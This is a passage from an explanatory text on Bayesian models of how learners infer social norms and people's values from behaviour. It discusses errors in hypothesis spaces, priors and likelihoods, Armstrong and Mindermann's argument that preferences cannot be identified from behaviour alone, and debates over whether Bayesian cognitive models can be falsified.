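The counts in the last column are in different units. Each violation in the island video was labeled, while each trip is a series of moves that the learner has to interpret. The 300 steps in the commons contain 900 actions.

One observation can also be far more informative than another. Counting how many times each one doubles or halves the odds between two hypotheses gives a rough comparison. A spill in the playgroup doubled the odds of the narrower rule once, and an apple left on someone else's land shifts the odds slightly less. An unpunished trip through a forbidden node halves the odds of the ban about 12 times. In the simulation by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, where agents hardly ever make mistakes, a single gift can double the odds 25 times.

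From these 2,000 decisions, the learner has to estimate six weights for each of 20 agents and work out their hidden relationships. After 500 decisions, it has seen only six or seven by each member of the other group, so the observations are few per person even though the total is large.

Cranefield and colleagues used ten trips, which is few compared with the 1,932 candidate norms. They scored only whether the learner's own trips complied, so it didn't have to pick out the seven real norms, which would take at least 64 yes-or-no answers. In the commons, 300 steps are few compared with the millions that model-free learners need. For some norms they are also few in absolute terms, since a duty that falls due every 30 steps comes up at most ten times.

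Saying that someone learned a rule from "one example" is misleading because it leaves out their earlier experience. A three-year-old who infers a rule from a single action has already had three years of handling everyday objects and being scolded, and an adult in an experiment has had decades of experience.

### Rules with a prior of zero

A modeller can go wrong in the hypothesis space, the prior or the likelihood, and these mistakes have different effects.

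Leaving a rule out of the hypothesis space gives it a prior of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the posterior is zero too, whatever the learner sees. The learner then has to explain the evidence with the hypotheses it has.

Suppose the town forbids walking on the lawn only on Sundays, but the newcomer considers only a daily ban or no ban at all. With the model of choice from the first example, we would expect about 44 of 50 walkers to keep to the path on Sundays and about 13 of 50 on other days. In total, 57 go round and 43 cross, which is about 32,000 times more probable with no ban than with a daily one. The newcomer becomes almost certain that the town has no ban, although the Sunday walkers are following one.

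A newcomer would have reached the right answer even with a prior of one in a billion on a Sunday ban, whereas no amount of evidence can raise a prior of zero. The Sunday walkers alone would have raised the odds of that ban, compared with no ban, to about a billion to one.

All the models have gaps like this. For example, the list of 68 norms in the commons contains no rule about taking turns to clean the river, so a learner could not infer one no matter how long it watched agents take turns. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that people might learn the six principles themselves from a richer space or grammar of abstract knowledge. This would make the gaps smaller but would not remove them, because any grammar also leaves something out.

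### When the prior matters

A wrong prior for a rule usually does less harm, as long as it isn't zero. In the commons, each apple that an agent leaves on someone else's land multiplies the odds of a ban by about 1.9. A learner that starts at 50% needs five such apples to become 95% sure. One that starts at 5% needs ten, and one that starts at 0.1%, a prior 50 times smaller, needs 16.

The prior matters much more when there are only one or two examples, as in most of the experiments on the scope of rules. It also matters when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, as the equivalent norms on the four-node graph do, because the evidence never changes their relative odds.

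Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call their choice of priors provisional and say that details such as the normal distribution don't affect their main results. This is plausible for their simulation, where the decisions are very informative, but it would be riskier to assume for a learner with eight noisy answers per person.

### Ten witnesses or one

An error in the likelihood can be worse, because more data may not correct it. Suppose ten people in a row keep to the path around the lawn. If the newcomer treats each person's choice as independent evidence, the likelihood ratios of 3.3 per person multiply to about 140,000, and the probability of a ban rises from 20% to 99.997%.

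If the last nine people followed the first, only the first choice is evidence, so the ratio is 3.3 and the probability should be 45%. If each of the nine instead has an 80% chance of copying the person in front and otherwise chooses independently, the probability should be 73%, the same as after two independent walkers.

None of the norm learners in the table takes copying into account. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents assume that everyone else already knows the norms, so they treat even another learner's guess as expert testimony.

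### Confident and mistaken

Softmax choice allows only for random mistakes that become rarer as the stakes rise, but people also make the same mistake repeatedly.

Suppose someone could visit a lonely neighbour in the evening, which would lose them 10 units and gain the neighbour 60. This person gives the neighbour's welfare a weight of 1, but procrastinates and puts off the visit nine evenings out of ten. A learner starts with even odds between a weight of 1 and a weight of 0.2, and assumes γ = 0.5 and softmax choice with β = 0.2, as in the earlier example of gifts. A visit then has a utility of 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 60 = 25 with the higher weight, and 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0.2 × 60 = 1 with the lower one. The likelihood ratio of the higher weight to the lower is 1.8 for a visit and 0.015 for an evening without one. After one visit in ten evenings, the learner gives the higher weight a probability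 below 10⁻¹⁶.

A learner that knew about the procrastination would get a combined ratio of about 1.2 and a probability of 54%, so it would learn very little from the ten evenings about how much this person cares. Another month of observations would make the first learner even more certain of the wrong answer.

A learner can also be wrong about what causes what. Ambuehl and colleagues describe an analyst who wants to know whether eating salt shortens people's lives and assumes it could do so only by raising blood pressure. Even if salt intake and lifespan are uncorrelated, the analyst could infer a correlation as high as 0.5 by combining the link from salt to blood pressure with the link from blood pressure to lifespan. Similarly, a learner who assumes that norms work only by changing people's desires could misread someone who returns a tray out of duty but would rather leave it.

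Ambuehl and colleagues also discuss learners whose own actions produce the data. A mistaken model can lead such a learner to act in ways that seem to confirm the model. Something similar happened among the agents that stopped moving while facing east, because each agent treated the others' obedience as evidence.

### Whether behaviour can reveal values at all

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't separate people's mistakes from their values, so a learner that sees only behaviour can't correct for the mistakes by inferring both.

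They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's biases and errors. They then suppose that an observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help, and ask which pairs of reward function and planner fit this behaviour.

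The answer is that every reward function fits. Take any reward function you like, and pair it with a planner that produces the person's actual behaviour whatever the rewards are. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of the behaviour given someone's values is

P(behaviour | values) = Σ P(behaviour | values, planner) × P(planner)

where the sum runs over all planners. Without a prior over planners, this likelihood has no definite value.

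One might hope that a preference for simple explanations would rule out the silly pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and find that some of the silliest pairs are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and would behave this way regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and always succeeds.
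- The person wants the opposite of what they do at each moment, and always fails.

Each of these takes little more code than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account of human planning would have to include much more, because it would have to specify the size of each bias. For example, people will pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

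Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible account of a person's behaviour from its opposite. If you reverse both what the person wants and how they pursue it, the behaviour stays the same and the program becomes only slightly longer.

The first part of the argument, that any reward function fits, has a straightforward proof. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that realistic accounts are more complex than the silly ones, and they support this with informal arguments, such as the long history of failed attempts to find a simple theory of human rationality. The results about simplicity also depend on a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. But the conclusion seems to need little more than the mirror images, which are hard to avoid.

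### How far the argument reaches

None of the models in the table infers an unrestricted planner. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues fix the choice rule in advance, with a positive β, and limit the weight on each person's welfare to between 0 and 1. Without these restrictions, β could be negative and the values could be reversed, and the learner couldn't tell a generous person from a spiteful one who reliably picks the option they like less, because exp(β × V) stays the same when both β and V change sign.

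The argument shows that these inferences, though still possible, rest partly on assumptions that the behaviour can't confirm. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few of them would be enough to infer the rest from data. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must share such assumptions.

Models that learn norms also need built-in assumptions. Cranefield and colleagues assume that an observer can recognise a sanction as negative before it knows any norms. Without this assumption, the observer couldn't tell whether an agent shouting at a traveller was sanctioning the traveller or cheering.

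A learner can relax the choice rule a little without leaving it completely open. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work by Evans and colleagues, who infer people's preferences together with specific biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future. A learner whose list of possible biases includes procrastination could do much better with the neighbour's visitor. If the visits stayed at one evening in ten even when the neighbour would gain far more, that would suggest procrastination rather than indifference. But somebody has to write the list, and it can't include every possible planner.

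How much this matters depends on the learner's purpose. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* discusses two theories that make identical predictions. No data can change their relative probability, but either works equally well for prediction. An agent that only wants to avoid breaking a town's rules is in roughly this position, since it mainly has to predict what people will do and what they will object to.

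Someone who keeps staying home instead of visiting a neighbour may want to go but procrastinate, or may not care about the visit. The two explanations may predict the same evenings at home, but an assistant acting on the person's behalf should respond differently to each. It should send a reminder if it thinks the person wants to visit, and leave them alone if it thinks they don't care.

The experiments on how people judge each other are largely unaffected, because they test whether people's inferences match a model's, not whether those inferences are true.

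### Whether a Bayesian model can fit anything

A modeller who can choose the hypotheses, the prior and the likelihood may be able to make a Bayesian model fit any result. Bowers and Davis (2012) raise this objection to Bayesian psychology in general in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*. They argue that the models are unfalsifiable because researchers can alter priors, likelihoods and utility functions in many arbitrary ways to account for their data. They also argue that the models rarely predict data better than the alternatives.

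The island experiment is a good test of the first charge because its model makes precise predictions. The table compares the adults' answers with two versions of the model. The first has a prior of 10 to 1 in favour of a rule for everyone. The second has a prior of 1.6 to 1 and counts the four violations as one.

| Size of the group in the video | Adults who extended the rule | Prior of 10 to 1 | Prior of 1.6 to 1, violations discounted |
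|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the island | 28% | 2% | 24% |
| 50% | 39% | 38% | 44% |
| 80% | 48% | 80% | 56% |
| 100% | 70% | 91% | 62% |

The first version fails badly, as it would with any single prior, so the model can be falsified as long as its likelihood stays fixed. The second version comes within nine points of every answer. But the only reason to choose this discount is that it fits, which is what Bowers and Davis object to. A fair test would keep the discount and predict the answers to a new experiment, perhaps with eight violations instead of four.

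Some experimenters, such as Tan and Ong, avoided this problem by measuring their model's inputs separately, but others, such as Horner and colleagues, did not. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* raises a related worry about which tasks researchers select and which model they use for each. A reader who sees only the successful combinations of task and model will overestimate how well the theory does.

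Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) reply to Bowers and Davis in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*. They say the critics misdescribe why researchers build Bayesian models and how they use them, and don't compare the Bayesian approach with specific alternatives. Researchers who study norms and values have made some such comparisons, with mixed results. Continuous welfare weights clearly outperformed a large set of models that sorted people into types, but in the first experiment on inverse planning, a simple heuristic did almost as well as the best Bayesian model.

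The two sides also disagree about what a good fit would show. Griffiths and colleagues say Bayesian models can explain behaviour by showing that it is a good solution to a problem. Bowers and Davis answer that, in practice, researchers also treat a model's success as evidence that people are close to optimal. The research on welfare weights shows why that inference can be wrong, since people may update sensibly from inaccurate expectations.

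Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment*, object instead that much of this research tries to explain behaviour from rational principles alone and ignores the mental processes that produce it. For example, the simulations by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues don't show that a child's mind uses anything like their simulated learner's algorithm. Chater, Goodman and colleagues, in *The imaginary fundamentalists*, reply that the criticism would be right if such fundamentalists existed, but Bayesian researchers care a great deal about algorithms and mental representations. The recent model of people who consider only a few guesses at a time supports this reply, because it also predicts how the order of the evidence misleads them.

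In *Probabilistic models as theories of children's minds*, Gopnik defends the more modest position that children have causal models of the world and that Bayesian inference is one of the ways they learn them. This allows for learning by imitation, habit and plain instruction as well. The dispute hardly matters for software agents, because an agent that learns a town's rules quickly and correctly is useful whether or not people learn them the same way.

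### How much to build in

A designer still has to decide how much a learner should know at the start, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe as a trade-off. A machine with too little built-in structure learns slowly and generalises badly to new people and situations, while one with too much may be unable to represent the variety of values that people hold.

In their society of 20, a learner without principles would have to estimate 380 weights, and 40 more when a newcomer arrived. With the six principles, it has to infer only the newcomer's six weights and unseen relationships, and it can start from the average for the newcomer's group. But it can't represent a value that the principles leave out, such as giving people what they deserve.

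Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues regard their model as just one point between these extremes. Cranefield and Dhiman's grammar is more flexible than a fixed list of norms, but it was hard for their sampler to search thoroughly. A language model can generate rules that no designer thought of, though it may also generate many spurious ones.

Another way to ease the trade-off is to give the learner better evidence. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that a child or a machine could ask about the cases it finds ambiguous, and could also learn from what people say about their values. If someone says "Family comes first!", the learner can infer that kin has a higher weight than the other principles. Six principles can be ranked in 720 ways, and only 120 put kin at the top, so the learner can rule out five-sixths of the rankings from that one remark.
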